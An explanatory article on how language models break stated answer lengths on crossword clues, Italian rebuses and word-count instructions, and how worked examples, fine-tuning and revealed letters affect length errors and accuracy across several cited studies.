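# Wrong-length answers from language models, and what examples and revealed letters do about them

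## Tasks with a fixed answer length and how violations are measured

A length constraint is a stated requirement that an answer have a given number of letters, words or other units. Crossword clues have one, as do many form fields and interface labels. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have often broken these constraints even when the prompt (the text a user gives the model) stated the number plainly.

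In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models short factual questions to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and used a program to count the words in each answer. With the plainest wording, "Answer using exactly N words", 49.5% of the answers from the eleven models in the main analysis had the right count. The misses were generally small, with an average error of 0.71 words across all answers, correct ones included.

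On crosswords, by contrast, Chatterjee (2026), in *Darmok*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each of the seven puzzles of the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship three times, one whole puzzle per prompt, and the model completed all 21 grids without an error. GPT-6 Astra is a reasoning model, which means its developers trained it to write out long working before it answers. Zhan and colleagues ran the one recent OpenAI model in their panel, GPT-5.5, with its reasoning effort set to none, which probably explains some of the gap. In 2024, when experiments on crosswords and length began in earnest, no model came close to either result.

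### One clue and four replies

*Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?* (Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar, 2024) gives the example clue "Never upset a Sci Fi writer (5)", whose answer is VERNE, for Jules Verne. The number in brackets is the enumeration, which gives the number of letters in each word of the answer. "A Sci Fi writer" is the definition, which means the same as the answer. The rest is the wordplay, which shows how to build the answer from letters. "Never" supplies the letters, and "upset" is the indicator, a word that signals which operation to carry out, here an anagram. The American magazine *The Nation* used the same indicator in "Sad, staid, upset, and provocative artists (8)", where the letters of "sad, staid" make DADAISTS.

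Suppose a model answers ASIMOV to a clue for a science fiction writer, and the grid has five squares. The definition fits, but the name has six letters. Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues report real cases in *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) where the model's answer was close in meaning but the wrong length, such as LECTURER for PROFESSOR and NANNA for GRANNY.

WELLS has the required five letters, and H. G. Wells fits the definition, but the answer is wrong because "never" contains no W. A program that checks only the length will accept it. Chatterjee got such replies when asking models for several candidate answers to one clue. After the first one or two, the lists filled up with plausible guesses that matched the definition and the enumeration but did not fit the wordplay.

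A third model might write "Verne, the French author". A person would accept that answer, but it doesn't fit in the grid, and a program that compares the whole reply with the answer key will mark it wrong. Sadallah and colleagues show a real example in which a model replied "in the dark about it all" to a clue whose answer was "in the dark" (2,3,4). The problem here is that the model keeps writing after it has given the answer, and fixing that may not involve counting letters.

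Only the bare reply VERNE is both compliant and correct. A reply is compliant if it meets the stated length or format, even if the answer is wrong, as with WELLS.

### Straight clues, cryptic clues and crossing letters

VERNE comes from a cryptic crossword, the dominant kind in Britain. American newspapers mostly print straight crosswords, whose clues are plain definitions or questions. Chatterjee compares the two using the answer LIMA. A straight clue could be "Capital of Peru", and the solver would read the length off the grid. A cryptic clue could be "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)". "Note" gives MI, the third note of the sung scale, and "aluminium" gives the chemical symbol AL. "Invested in" puts MI inside AL, making AMIL. "Raised" reverses the letters, because the answer runs down the grid, giving LIMA, a capital. British puzzles print the enumeration after the clue. For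 example, (7) means a single word of seven letters, (5,5) means two words of five letters each, and (4-6) means four letters, a hyphen and six more letters.

A straight crossword clue often has several good answers. For example, "tree" in three letters could be ash, elm or oak. A cryptic clue usually has one, because the definition and the wordplay must lead to the same letters. *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* (Rozner, Potts and Mahowald, 2021) gives this as the reason for studying cryptic clues one at a time, without the grid.

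The grid still matters to human solvers because of its crossing letters, which are shared by an across answer and a down answer. Solving either answer reveals part of the other. Practically every letter in an American grid is a crossing letter, but in the *Times* grids that Chatterjee measured, 40% to 50% of the letters in each word have no crossing. How much a crossing helps depends on its position. For the science fiction writer, knowing that the second letter is E leaves both VERNE and WELLS possible, while knowing that the third letter is R rules out WELLS.

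Most experiments on language models present each clue alone, without letters from crossing answers. Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar (2024) did this deliberately in *What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?* to test how models interpret a clue. They concede that it is unlike real solving, where a person has twenty or thirty clues in one grid and each solved answer gives letters for the answers that cross it. Scores on isolated clues therefore come from a harder task than solving a newspaper crossword.

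### Why crosswords became the main test bed

A crossword clue comes with an explicit answer length, which a program can check without judging quality. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from "verifiable instructions" such as "write 450 to 500 words" or "use no commas". It has 25 types of instruction spread over 541 prompts. Its word limits mostly take the form of "at least", "around" or "at most", and it has no answer key, so a 460-word essay can meet the limit and still be nonsense. A crossword clue has both an exact length and a reference answer, the single answer stored in the key, so each reply can be checked for length and correctness.

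Accuracy is hard to judge without an answer key, as *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) illustrates. Baxi asked nine models to explain concepts such as recursion and photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, and three other models judged the results. The judges agreed almost perfectly on compliance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but their kappa on accuracy was only 0.25. The correlation between compliance and accuracy was only 0.19. The two may be independent, as Baxi concludes, but the judges' disagreement about accuracy adds noise, which also pulls the correlation towards zero.

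Crossword clues are also plentiful. Rozner and colleagues collected 142,380 from *The Guardian*, and *Cryptonite* (2021) has roughly half a million from *The Times* and *The Telegraph*. For a human comparison, Sadallah and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which expert solvers got 99% of cryptic clues right and self-described amateurs got 74%. Saha and colleagues argue that lessons from crosswords should carry over to other constrained writing, such as verse with a fixed number of syllables.

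A weakness of these tasks is that they accept only one reference answer. In a riddle test in *CulturalCrosswords* (Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight et al., 2026), GPT-5.5 changed its answer from COCACOLA to COKE once the prompt included the length. The model had already identified the right drink, and the length showed which name was in the answer key. A stated length is therefore a hint as well as a constraint, and a higher score with it may reflect either better understanding or only the choice of the expected form.

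Older models could use the enumeration, at least after training on it. Both baseline models in *Cryptonite* lost accuracy when the clues came without their enumerations. Rozner and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model from before the chatbot era, on *Guardian* clues and looked at its ten best guesses for each test clue. With the enumeration, 48.5% of the guesses had the right length, compared with 16.2% without it. The number of words was much easier for T5 than the number of letters, and 97.9% of its guesses with the enumeration had the right word count.

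### What goes into the model

Unlike the earlier models, the chat models in the later experiments had been instruction-tuned. A language model first learns to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. In the experiments of *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selecting the best training examples improved knowledge and the quality of answers, but the gains did not carry over to IFEval, a test of instruction following, where training on the full set worked better.

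Models read and write text in tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. "Verne" can be a single token, and nothing in that token shows that the word has five letters.

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question. A "5-shot" prompt has five examples, and a "zero-shot" prompt has none. One example in the prompts of Sadallah and colleagues pairs the clue "Henry has books stolen (3)" with the answer "hot", which is H for Henry followed by OT, the books of the Old Testament. Such an example shows a bit of method as well as the format of an acceptable reply, a single word with nothing else, and a model might pick up the format without the method.

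A letter template is a row of placeholders, one per letter of the answer. The template for VERNE is `*****`, or `**R**` with the middle letter filled in. Revealed letters are correct letters that the prompt supplies in their proper positions. They serve the same purpose as crossing letters in a partly filled crossword grid.

### Exact match, length errors and accuracy

Studies often use two measures. Exact match counts a response as right only if it equals the reference answer letter for letter, usually after a program standardizes capitals, spaces and hyphens. The length error rate is the share of responses that differ in length from the correct answer. Some experimenters cut off whatever runs past the enumeration before grading, which changes the verdict on one of the four replies.

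| Reply | Exact match | Length error | Exact match after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | no | yes | no |
| WELLS | no | no | no |
| Verne, the French author | no | yes | yes |
| VERNE | yes | no | yes |

The length error rate counts both ASIMOV and "Verne, the French author" as errors, although only the second names the right writer. Someone therefore has to read the replies to find out what caused a high rate.

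Other scoring rules hide violations. Rozner and colleagues threw out every guess of the wrong length before grading, because a human solver could not write such a word into the grid. With this filter, the share of clues for which T5's ten guesses included the right answer rose from 28.1% to 33.9%. The filtered score is a fair measure of solving, but it doesn't show how often the model got the length wrong. Zhou and colleagues report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, their program also checks the reply without its first or last line, so that an opening like "Sure, here it is:" doesn't make the reply fail. They warn that this can excuse real violations, since a reply that breaks a word limit may meet it once a line is removed. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, counted everything visible, including headings.

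When exact match and length error both refer to the untouched replies, a simple identity connects them. A reply that equals the reference answer must have the right length, so

accuracy = P(right length) × P(correct, given right length).

The first factor is one minus the length error rate. Raising it may not improve accuracy, because the second factor can fall. In an invented example, a model answers 100 clues; 50 replies have the right length, and 10 of those are correct. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A new prompt then brings all 100 replies to the right length, and the 10 correct ones stay correct. If the 50 wrong-length replies were all like ASIMOV and became replies like WELLS, accuracy is still 10%, because the second factor has dropped to 0.1. If the 50 changed replies are right as often as the other 50, accuracy rises to 20%. It reaches 60% only if every wrong-length reply already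 contained the right answer and just lost its extra words.

The identity also means that accuracy cannot exceed the share of replies with the right length. This limit no longer holds when accuracy is calculated on trimmed replies and length errors on the original ones, as Sadallah and colleagues did. For a version of Mistral 7B that they trained on *Cryptonite* clues, they report an accuracy of 15.7% and a length error rate of 99%. Had both figures come from the same text, accuracy could not have exceeded 1%. The two figures therefore can't be combined to calculate the model's success rate on replies of the right length.

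Experimenters have tried to fix the failure by changing only the prompt. They have explained the limit more clearly, added worked examples, stated lengths, revealed letters, or had the model write out a running count. Any of these might raise the first factor. Revealed letters can also raise the second, since an R in the middle square rules out WELLS.

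## Clearer instructions and worked examples: LLaMA 2, Mistral and ChatGPT on cryptic clues

In 2024, Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar tried the two simplest of these changes, a clearer instruction and a few worked examples. They gave cryptic clues from *The Guardian* to three chat models: Meta's LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, and ChatGPT, which was the strongest. The first two were small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers ran compressed copies to reduce the computing power needed.

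The experimenters wrote a short "base" prompt and an "extended" prompt that explained the task at greater length. They included zero, three or ten solved clues as examples, chosen either at random or by indicator word. With the second method, a clue containing "upset" would come with other clues that use "upset". If a model can learn a method from examples, matched examples should help more than random ones, because they show the operation the clue requires.

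| Model | Examples in the prompt | Length error rate | Accuracy after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | none | 85–89% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | three or ten | about 81% at best | about 3% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 85–89% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | three or ten | about 75% at best | 4.4% |
| ChatGPT | all runs | 33–36% | 6.2–9.5% |

Three examples lowered the length error rate of both small models, and ten did not lower it further. The best few-shot score the study lists for Mistral is 4.6%, on a harder selection of clues, so matching the indicator words cannot have helped it much in solving cryptic clues either.

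ChatGPT did better on both measures, although its training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed, may have included some of the clues. The experimenters tested its base and extended prompts on different splits of the data into training and test clues, so its scores don't show which prompt was better.

### Answering first and stopping

The accuracy column is based on trimmed replies and the length column on untrimmed ones, so the reply "in the dark about it all" counted as both correct and the wrong length.

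Because of the trimming, the examples could raise a model's accuracy just by teaching it to put its answer first. If a model began with "The answer is", the trimming kept those words and cut off the answer itself. Learning to stop after the answer would not raise accuracy, since the trimming already removed any extra words. The rise from 0.2% to about 3% for LLaMA 2, and from 0.8% to 4.4% for Mistral, could mean that the examples taught the models to open with the answer or that they made the models slightly better at cryptic clues, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish between the two.

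Rozner and colleagues' T5 gives a rough baseline for judging whether the examples also taught the models to count letters. Its length error rate was about 84% when it did not see the enumerations, and a model that wrote bare answers and ignored the number in brackets would probably score about the same. LLaMA 2's rate was about 81% after three examples, which gives little reason to think that it counted. It may have kept adding extra words, or it may have written bare answers without regard to length. Mistral, at 75%, is a little more likely to have counted.

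Most of the replies that were the right length were wrong. Trimming doesn't change a reply that contains only the correct answer, so the share of untrimmed replies that were correct cannot exceed the accuracy in the table. About 25% of Mistral's replies were the right length, and at most 4.4% of all its replies were also correct, so roughly four in five or more of the right-length replies were wrong, like WELLS in the VERNE example. At least 64% of ChatGPT's replies were the right length and at most 9.5% were correct, so more than half of all its replies were the right length but wrong.

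ChatGPT's length error rate also stayed within three points across all its runs. It already mostly kept to the format, so examples seem to have added little. This fits the idea that examples mainly teach format. The lack of further gain from three to ten examples fits it too, but this is weak evidence, because a model that could not learn to count from examples would show the same result.

### Five, ten and twenty-five examples

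Later in 2024, Saha and colleagues tested larger numbers of examples with an explicit instruction. They told the model that the number of characters in brackets "must be strictly adhered to", explained that "Daily update (4)" calls for a four-character answer, and asked for no extra text. Each example was a single line with a clue, the answer's length and the answer. They also capped every reply at ten tokens, which prevented long explanations but left room for a few unwanted words.

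Seven models answered 2,000 straight clues from *The New York Times*, 2,000 cryptic clues from *Cryptonite* and 2,000 cryptic clues from *The Guardian*, once with five examples and once with ten. Accuracy was higher with ten examples in 15 of the 21 comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. The largest change was a fall of 1.45 points, for Llama 3 8B on the *New York Times* clues. Chance alone can produce a difference that large with 2,000 clues. All seven models gained on *Cryptonite*, but by one point at most. The experimenters also tried 25 examples and saw no benefit.

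Every prompt in this comparison had at least five examples, so it cannot show what the first few contributed, but it does make it unlikely that Sadallah and colleagues stopped adding examples too early. Given the same five examples, Llama 3 70B answered 27.2% of the *New York Times* clues correctly and GPT-4 Turbo 41.2%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller Mistral 7B.

Both studies tested Mistral 7B with ten examples and clues from the same *Guardian* test set. It scored 4.6% in Sadallah and colleagues' study and 2.0% in Saha and colleagues' study. Trimming may explain part of this gap, but the prompts and settings also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of trimming alone.

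### Fine-tuning and fuller instructions

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, and it should teach a format more firmly than any prompt. Sadallah and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 and Mistral on *Guardian* clues, which they divided into training and test sets in five different ways. The strictest division has about 76,000 training clues. After fine-tuning, between 67% and 96% of the models' replies still had the wrong length. Mistral still had a length error rate of 82% when an empty letter template replaced the bare number.

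Some of these models clearly had not learned to stop after giving an answer. The best example is the Mistral version trained on *Cryptonite*, which had an accuracy of 15.7% and a length error rate of 99%. At least nine in ten of its correct answers must have come from replies that began with the right answer and kept going. At least where the model knew the answer, then, its length errors came mostly from failing to stop, not from miscounting letters. A fault in how the training data marked the end of an answer could produce the same pattern.

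The fine-tuned models also offer the best comparison of the two prompts, because the study reports results with both prompts for each model and division. The extended prompt had a lower length error rate in five of the ten comparisons and a higher one in the other five. The average rate was 85.8% with the base prompt and 85.5% with the extended one. LLaMA 2's accuracy was slightly higher with the extended prompt in all five divisions, for instance 10.3% rather than 7.4% on the random division. Mistral's accuracy barely changed. On this evidence, the extended prompt had no effect on length, but it may have helped LLaMA 2, the weaker model, answer slightly more clues correctly.

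Much of what the models learned was specific answers. Crossword answers recur, so a random split puts clues with the same answer in both the training set and the test set. On such a split, the fine-tuned Mistral got 13.0% of the test clues right, compared with 4.4% for the version given only ten examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell to about 8% when the experimenters removed the repeats. The strictest split keeps all answers that start with the same two letters on one side, so that a model cannot benefit from having trained on a plural or another close relative of a test answer. On that split, the fine-tuned Mistral got 1.2%, while the version given ten examples and no training got 4.6%. ChatGPT, also working from examples alone, scored 8.9% on the random split and 9.5% on the strictest one.

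In a follow-up study, Sadallah and colleagues tested the wording of the prompt again, this time with LLaMA 3, Google's Gemma 2 and ChatGPT, and without examples or trimming. A fuller prompt that explained the letter count brought little or no gain, and Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 4.8% to 2.4%. Without trimming, such a fall can come from worse answers or just from more words around the same answers. *Cracking the Code* (Kotova, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the same researchers, compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on cryptic clues and two other kinds of puzzle. The effect of prompting varied with the task and the model, but task-specific information improved performance.

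A small model can make good use of answer length if its training is built around it. Porcelli, Di Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *FFT-UniBa at Cruciverb-IT*, fine-tuned an Italian version of T5 on roughly 370,000 crossword clues and a dictionary. They added two new tokens to its vocabulary for every answer length. For a four-letter answer, the input was the clue followed by a "start, length 4" token, and the training answer began with the same token and ended with an "end, length 4" token. To reproduce the training answers, the model had to write the end token exactly where a four-letter word was complete.

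With these tokens, the model's first guess was right for 55% of test clues, or 58% when a filter discarded guesses of the wrong length. A version trained without the tokens got 35%, or 48% with the filter. Because a gap remained even when all guesses had the right length, the tokens must also have helped the model find the right word. But removing the tokens also removed the length from the input, so the experiment shows the value of training with a known length. It doesn't show that special tokens work better than an ordinary "(4)" after the clue. Porcelli and colleagues also didn't test the closing token separately, though it is the part of the design aimed most directly at stopping a model from writing past its answer.

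### Italian rebuses

*Non Verbis, Sed Rebus* (Sarti, Caselli and colleagues, 2024) tests both few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on the Italian rebus, a puzzle that combines pictures and loose letters into a hidden phrase. The researchers replaced the pictures with crossword definitions so that a language model could read them. One rebus reads M, "two attacking footballers", N, "used for eating ice cream", "barks and bites", NIA. The definitions give *ali* (wings), *coni* (cones) and *cane* (dog), which combine with the loose letters to spell MALINCONICANENIA. The puzzle comes with a key, here "11 5", which lists the length of each word in the solution. Splitting the string after the eleventh letter gives *malinconica nenia*, a melancholy lullaby.

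Sarti and colleagues gave four large models a prompt with five examples worked through step by step. The last step included the required length next to each word of the solution. The researchers also fine-tuned Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, on 81,000 rebuses in the same format. They then tested all five models on 2,000 new rebuses.

| Model | Solution words with the length in the key | Solution words correct | Whole solutions correct |
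|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B, five examples | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen 2 72B, five examples | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 53% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 83% | 43% | 24% |
| Phi-3 Mini, fine-tuned | 86% | 68% | 51% |

These percentages count words rather than whole replies, so they are not directly comparable with the length error rates for crosswords. The prompted models all received examples in the same format, with the lengths spelled out, but their percentages still ranged from 16% to 83%. The choice of model clearly mattered a great deal. The effect of the examples is unknown because the researchers did not run the models without them.

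The identity for crossword answers also works for single words here. About half of the words with the right length were correct for both GPT-4o (27 out of 53) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (43 out of 83), so Claude's relative lead in correct words almost exactly matches its relative lead in fitting words. The researchers saw a similar difference when they read the replies. GPT-4o tended to produce a grammatical phrase even if its word lengths didn't match the key, while Claude kept to the lengths more often. For example, where the solution began with the eight-letter *sappiate*, GPT-4o wrote the ten-letter *spettacolo*.

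Phi-3 had the best figures in every column, largely because it had memorized words from training. It solved 82% of the 1,061 test rebuses in which every word needed for the definitions had occurred in training, but only 16% of the 939 with at least one new word. On the definitions themselves, it found 96% of the familiar words and 20% of the new ones. The second group of rebuses was not much harder in itself, since GPT-4o's score fell only from 12% to 9% and Claude's from 27% to 22%. Claude, given five examples, therefore did better on rebuses with a new word than Phi-3, which had trained on 81,000 examples.

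One failed rebus shows how an unfamiliar word can lead to length errors. Its solution is *studentessa liceale di Legnano* (a schoolgirl from Legnano), with the key "11 7 2 7". One of the definitions, "has serrated leaves", stands for *salice* (willow), a word that had not appeared in Phi-3's training. Phi-3 wrote *aro*, which is not a word. This left the string three letters short, so it could not be divided to match the key. Phi-3 then wrote *studentesaro*, with twelve letters instead of eleven, and ended with *nanano*, with six instead of seven. A length check would record two errors, both resulting from the unfamiliar word.

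The same dependence makes it hard to say whether Phi-3 learned to count. After 500 training steps, 66% of its solution words had the right length and 36% were correct. By the end of training, 86% had the right length and 68% were correct. The share of correct words rose by 32 points and the share of right-length words by 20, so better recall of words is enough to explain the improvement in length.

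### Worked examples in newer models

Experiments with school math problems test more directly whether examples teach format or method. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave models word problems with up to eight worked solutions in the prompt and told them to put their answer in a box. Prompts without examples scored highest once the researchers changed the scoring program to read the box. Examples had seemed to help under the standard program, which took the last number in a reply as the answer, because models without examples often used the box and lost points for it.

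They also blanked out parts of the examples, still using the original scoring program. Accuracy fell as they masked the questions and then the solutions too, but the examples still helped somewhat when only the closing phrase "So the answer is" remained in each. When they removed that phrase as well, accuracy fell to the level without examples. Because the phrase contains no mathematics, it must have helped by showing the form of the reply.

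This held for 2024 models such as Qwen 2.5 and the larger versions of LLaMA 3, but not for LLaMA 2 7B, one of the models in the crossword study. With the corrected scoring, examples still raised its accuracy significantly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples supplied steps the model could not produce by itself. Some of LLaMA 2's small gain on cryptic clues may therefore have been real help with solving, although the crossword examples gave only a clue and its answer, with no steps to copy.

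Long reasoning may help a model keep to a limit or distract it from one. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted the instructions that 13 models broke in business question answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,094 with its reasoning mode on and 1,202 with it off. GPT-5 did better than the other reasoning models, but Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 also did well without reasoning.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found the opposite effect on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions. When the prompt told models to reason step by step first, 13 of 14 followed fewer instructions. Models with built-in reasoning also scored slightly below their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning helped with some exact demands, such as using 15 capitalized words, but hurt with others, and exceeding a word limit was a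 common failure.

Li and colleagues then tried to prevent the failures that reasoning had caused. They collected typical ones, corrected them, and put the corrected versions into the prompt as worked examples. The table gives the share of IFEval instructions that six of the models followed.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
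| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the examples to the reasoning prompt raised the scores of six of the 13 models with results for all three prompts and lowered the scores of the other seven. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a very small reasoning model, which went from 16.8% to 22.0%, scored higher than they had with the plain prompt, which included neither reasoning nor examples.

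The Llama losses are oddly large, but they probably don't reflect a general loss of the ability to follow instructions. On ComplexBench, a benchmark whose instructions combine several conditions, the same kind of repair raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 60.2% to 66.8%, the same as its score with the plain prompt. IFEval mixes many types of instruction, and an example of one type can be a poor guide to answering another. This is less of a problem for crossword prompts, because every example and question calls for the same kind of reply.

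## Revealing some letters of the answer: Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo

Most of Mistral's replies were still the wrong length even with clearer instructions and worked examples, so Sadallah and colleagues tried showing the length as well as stating it. They put a template under each clue, with one asterisk for each letter of the answer, and told the model to replace the asterisks with the answer's letters. In some runs, they filled in some of the letters beforehand.

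One of their clues, with the enumeration (5,3), defines its answer as a "number of copies produced" and continues "of picture for all to see in the navy". The answer is PRINT RUN. "Picture" gives PRINT, and "for all to see" gives U, the British film certificate for all ages, which goes inside RN for the Royal Navy. The empty template is `***** ***`, and with two letters revealed it might be `*R*** **N`. The enumeration stayed in the clue, so the prompt gave the length twice, as a pair of numbers and as rows of symbols.

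The experimenters fine-tuned Mistral 7B on clues with such templates and tested it on the strictest split of the *Guardian* clues. In the runs that revealed letters, they chose the letters at random and always showed at least one.

| Letters revealed | Accuracy | Length error rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3% | 82% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 70% |
| 70% | 27.0% | 35% |

The asterisks alone changed almost nothing. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on the same split without a template, its accuracy was 1.2%, and its length error rate was 80% with the base prompt and 89% with the extended one. The length error rate with the empty template, 82%, lies between those two. This may be because many models' vocabularies merge runs of the same symbol, so five asterisks may reach the model as one or two tokens. Counting them would then be no easier than counting the letters of a word. Nobody tested this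 explanation on Mistral.

Revealing letters made a large difference, but even with 70% of the letters in place, about a third of Mistral's replies had the wrong length. At that level, a ten-letter answer has only three letters missing. A simple program could get every length right by copying the template and replacing each asterisk with any letter. The published figures don't separate badly copied templates from good answers followed by extra words, so Mistral's habit of writing past the answer may account for some of the errors.

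These results also depend on Mistral's training on tens of thousands of clues in the test format, so the table shows what the model could learn to do with a template. A user who pastes a template into a prompt for an ordinary chat model may benefit much less.

### Five examples and no fine-tuning

Saha and colleagues tested four models without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained five solved examples, followed by a clue, the answer's length and a pattern with underscores for the missing letters. The examples had the same form as the question and the same share of letters revealed, so the models could see how an answer fits into a pattern. The prompt still included the instruction that the length "must be strictly adhered to".

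For a hint level of k percent, the number of revealed letters was

h = max(1, round(k/100 × length of the answer)).

A four-letter answer therefore had one letter revealed at 25%, two at 50% and three at 70%. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 straight clues from *The New York Times* and 2,000 cryptic clues from the same *Guardian* split that Sadallah and colleagues used. The researchers tested the 70% level only with GPT-4 Turbo on the cryptic clues, to compare it with the fine-tuned Mistral.

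| Model | Clues | No letters | 25% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | straight | 11.0% | 9.7% | 12.0% | not run |
| Llama 3 8B | straight | 15.8% | 19.7% | 24.7% | not run |
| Llama 3 70B | straight | 27.2% | 31.8% | 45.3% | not run |
| GPT-4 Turbo | straight | 41.2% | 60.0% | 75.8% | not run |
| Mistral 7B | cryptic | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.8% | not run |
| Llama 3 8B | cryptic | 1.3% | 2.9% | 6.3% | not run |
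| Llama 3 70B | cryptic | 6.4% | 11.5% | 20.4% | not run |
| GPT-4 Turbo | cryptic | 18.7% | 33.7% | 52.9% | 76.3% |

With 70% of the letters revealed, GPT-4 Turbo got 76.3% of the cryptic clues right, 2.8 times the score of the fine-tuned Mistral. The only score in the table that fell was Mistral's on straight clues, which dropped by just over one point with 25% of the letters revealed. Chance could produce a drop that small with 2,000 clues. Still, Mistral had gained only one point on straight clues with half the letters revealed, so those letters barely helped.

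Stronger models gained more from the hints. Revealing half the letters raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by about 34 points on both straight and cryptic clues. Llama 3 70B gained 18 points on straight clues and 14 on cryptic ones, and Llama 3 8B gained 9 and 5. All four models received the same kind of hint, so the table partly measures how well each could use a letter at a known position, which is a separate skill for a program that reads tokens. A model may know that Verne wrote science fiction, but an R in the middle square helps it only if it also has some grasp of how the name is spelled.

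Fine-tuning seems to have taught Mistral some of this skill. Without any letters, the fine-tuned version scored 1.3% on the cryptic clues, and the version prompted with five examples scored 1.7%. But the fine-tuned version reached 5.1% with a fifth of the letters, while the prompted version reached only 4.8% with half of them. Different scoring may explain some of the gap, because Sadallah and colleagues graded trimmed replies in their other fine-tuning runs and don't state whether they did so here.

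Saha and colleagues report length error rates only for prompts without revealed letters, even in their appendix, so how much the letters improved the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers is mostly unknown. But every correct answer has the right length, so the share of wrong-length answers cannot exceed the share of incorrect ones. With 70% of the letters revealed, that limit is 23.7%, compared with a wrong-length rate of 26.2% without letters. The rate therefore fell by at least 2.5 points, and it may have fallen by far more. For the straight clues, the limit with 50% of the letters revealed is 24.2%, which is above the 16.9% rate without letters, so it does not show whether the rate fell.

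### Solving `_T_P` without reading the clue

Because revealed letters are part of the answer, a model that gets more clues right after seeing them may be following the length constraint better, or it may have less left to find. A few letters can reveal much of an answer. In the sample grid from Saha and colleagues, two down answers supply the second and fourth letters of 14 across, leaving `_T_P`.

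STEP, STOP and ATOP are the only everyday English words that fit. Scrabble dictionaries add a few rare ones, such as ATAP. A solver that picks one of the three at random, without using the clue, would be right a third of the time, which beats GPT-4 Turbo's 18.7% on cryptic clues. Always picking the word that appears most often in crosswords would do at least as well. Either way, every answer would have four letters, so the length error rate would be zero.

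The share of letters revealed is a poor guide to how much they give away. The table shows several patterns for the answer STEP.

| Pattern | Everyday words that fit | Chance of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| `S__P` | about 15, including SHIP, SOUP and SWAP | 1 in 15 |
| `_T_P` | STEP, STOP, ATOP | 1 in 3 |
| `ST_P` | STEP, STOP | 1 in 2 |
| `_TEP` | STEP | certain |

The first two patterns both reveal 50% of the letters, but a blind guess is five times as likely to succeed with the second.

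Rare letters narrow down the answer the most. Bilisoly (2014), in *Language-based Examples in the Statistics Classroom*, searched a standard word list for seven-letter words with B in fourth place and U at the end. Only *jambeau*, an obscure word for a piece of leg armour, fitted, so the two letters were enough to identify it without a clue.

That is an extreme case, since few English words end in U. For a rougher average, Bilisoly's letter counts for Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are useful. Two letters picked at random from the book are the same about once in 15 tries (the sum of the squared letter frequencies is 0.065). So a revealed letter should rule out about 14 of every 15 wrong words. If a word list has N words of the right length and the prompt reveals h letters, the number of wrong words that still fit is roughly

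N / 15^h.

Suppose the list has 4,000 four-letter words and 30,000 eight-letter words, which are plausible sizes for a large one.

| Letters revealed | Wrong four-letter words left | Wrong eight-letter words left |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| 25% | about 270 | about 130 |
| 50% | about 18 | fewer than 1 |
| 70% | about 1 | almost none |

The estimate treats the letters of a word as independent, but many English words share endings such as -ING, so more wrong words fit the revealed letters than the formula predicts. Even so, it shows when the revealed letters start to replace solving the clue. With 25% of the letters revealed, a solver still needs the clue to choose among a hundred or more words. At 50%, a long answer is often the only word that fits. At 70%, finding the answer is largely a matter of looking it up, if the word is in the list.

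### A word-list search beside GPT-4 Turbo

A year later, Andrews and Witteveen (2025) ran a search of this kind in *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving*. Their program took the crossword dictionary entries that fitted the known letters and picked the one closest in meaning to the whole clue, including its misleading words. It measured closeness with FastText, an older and much smaller kind of language software that turns a word or phrase into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. FastText cannot solve an anagram or take a clue apart.

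The test used two sets of 200 clues from *Cryptonite*. GPT-4 Turbo's scores are those from Saha and colleagues' *Guardian* clues.

| Letters revealed | Word-list search, first set | Word-list search, second set | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.5% | 21.0% | 33.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62.0% | 52.9% |
| 70% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 76.3% |

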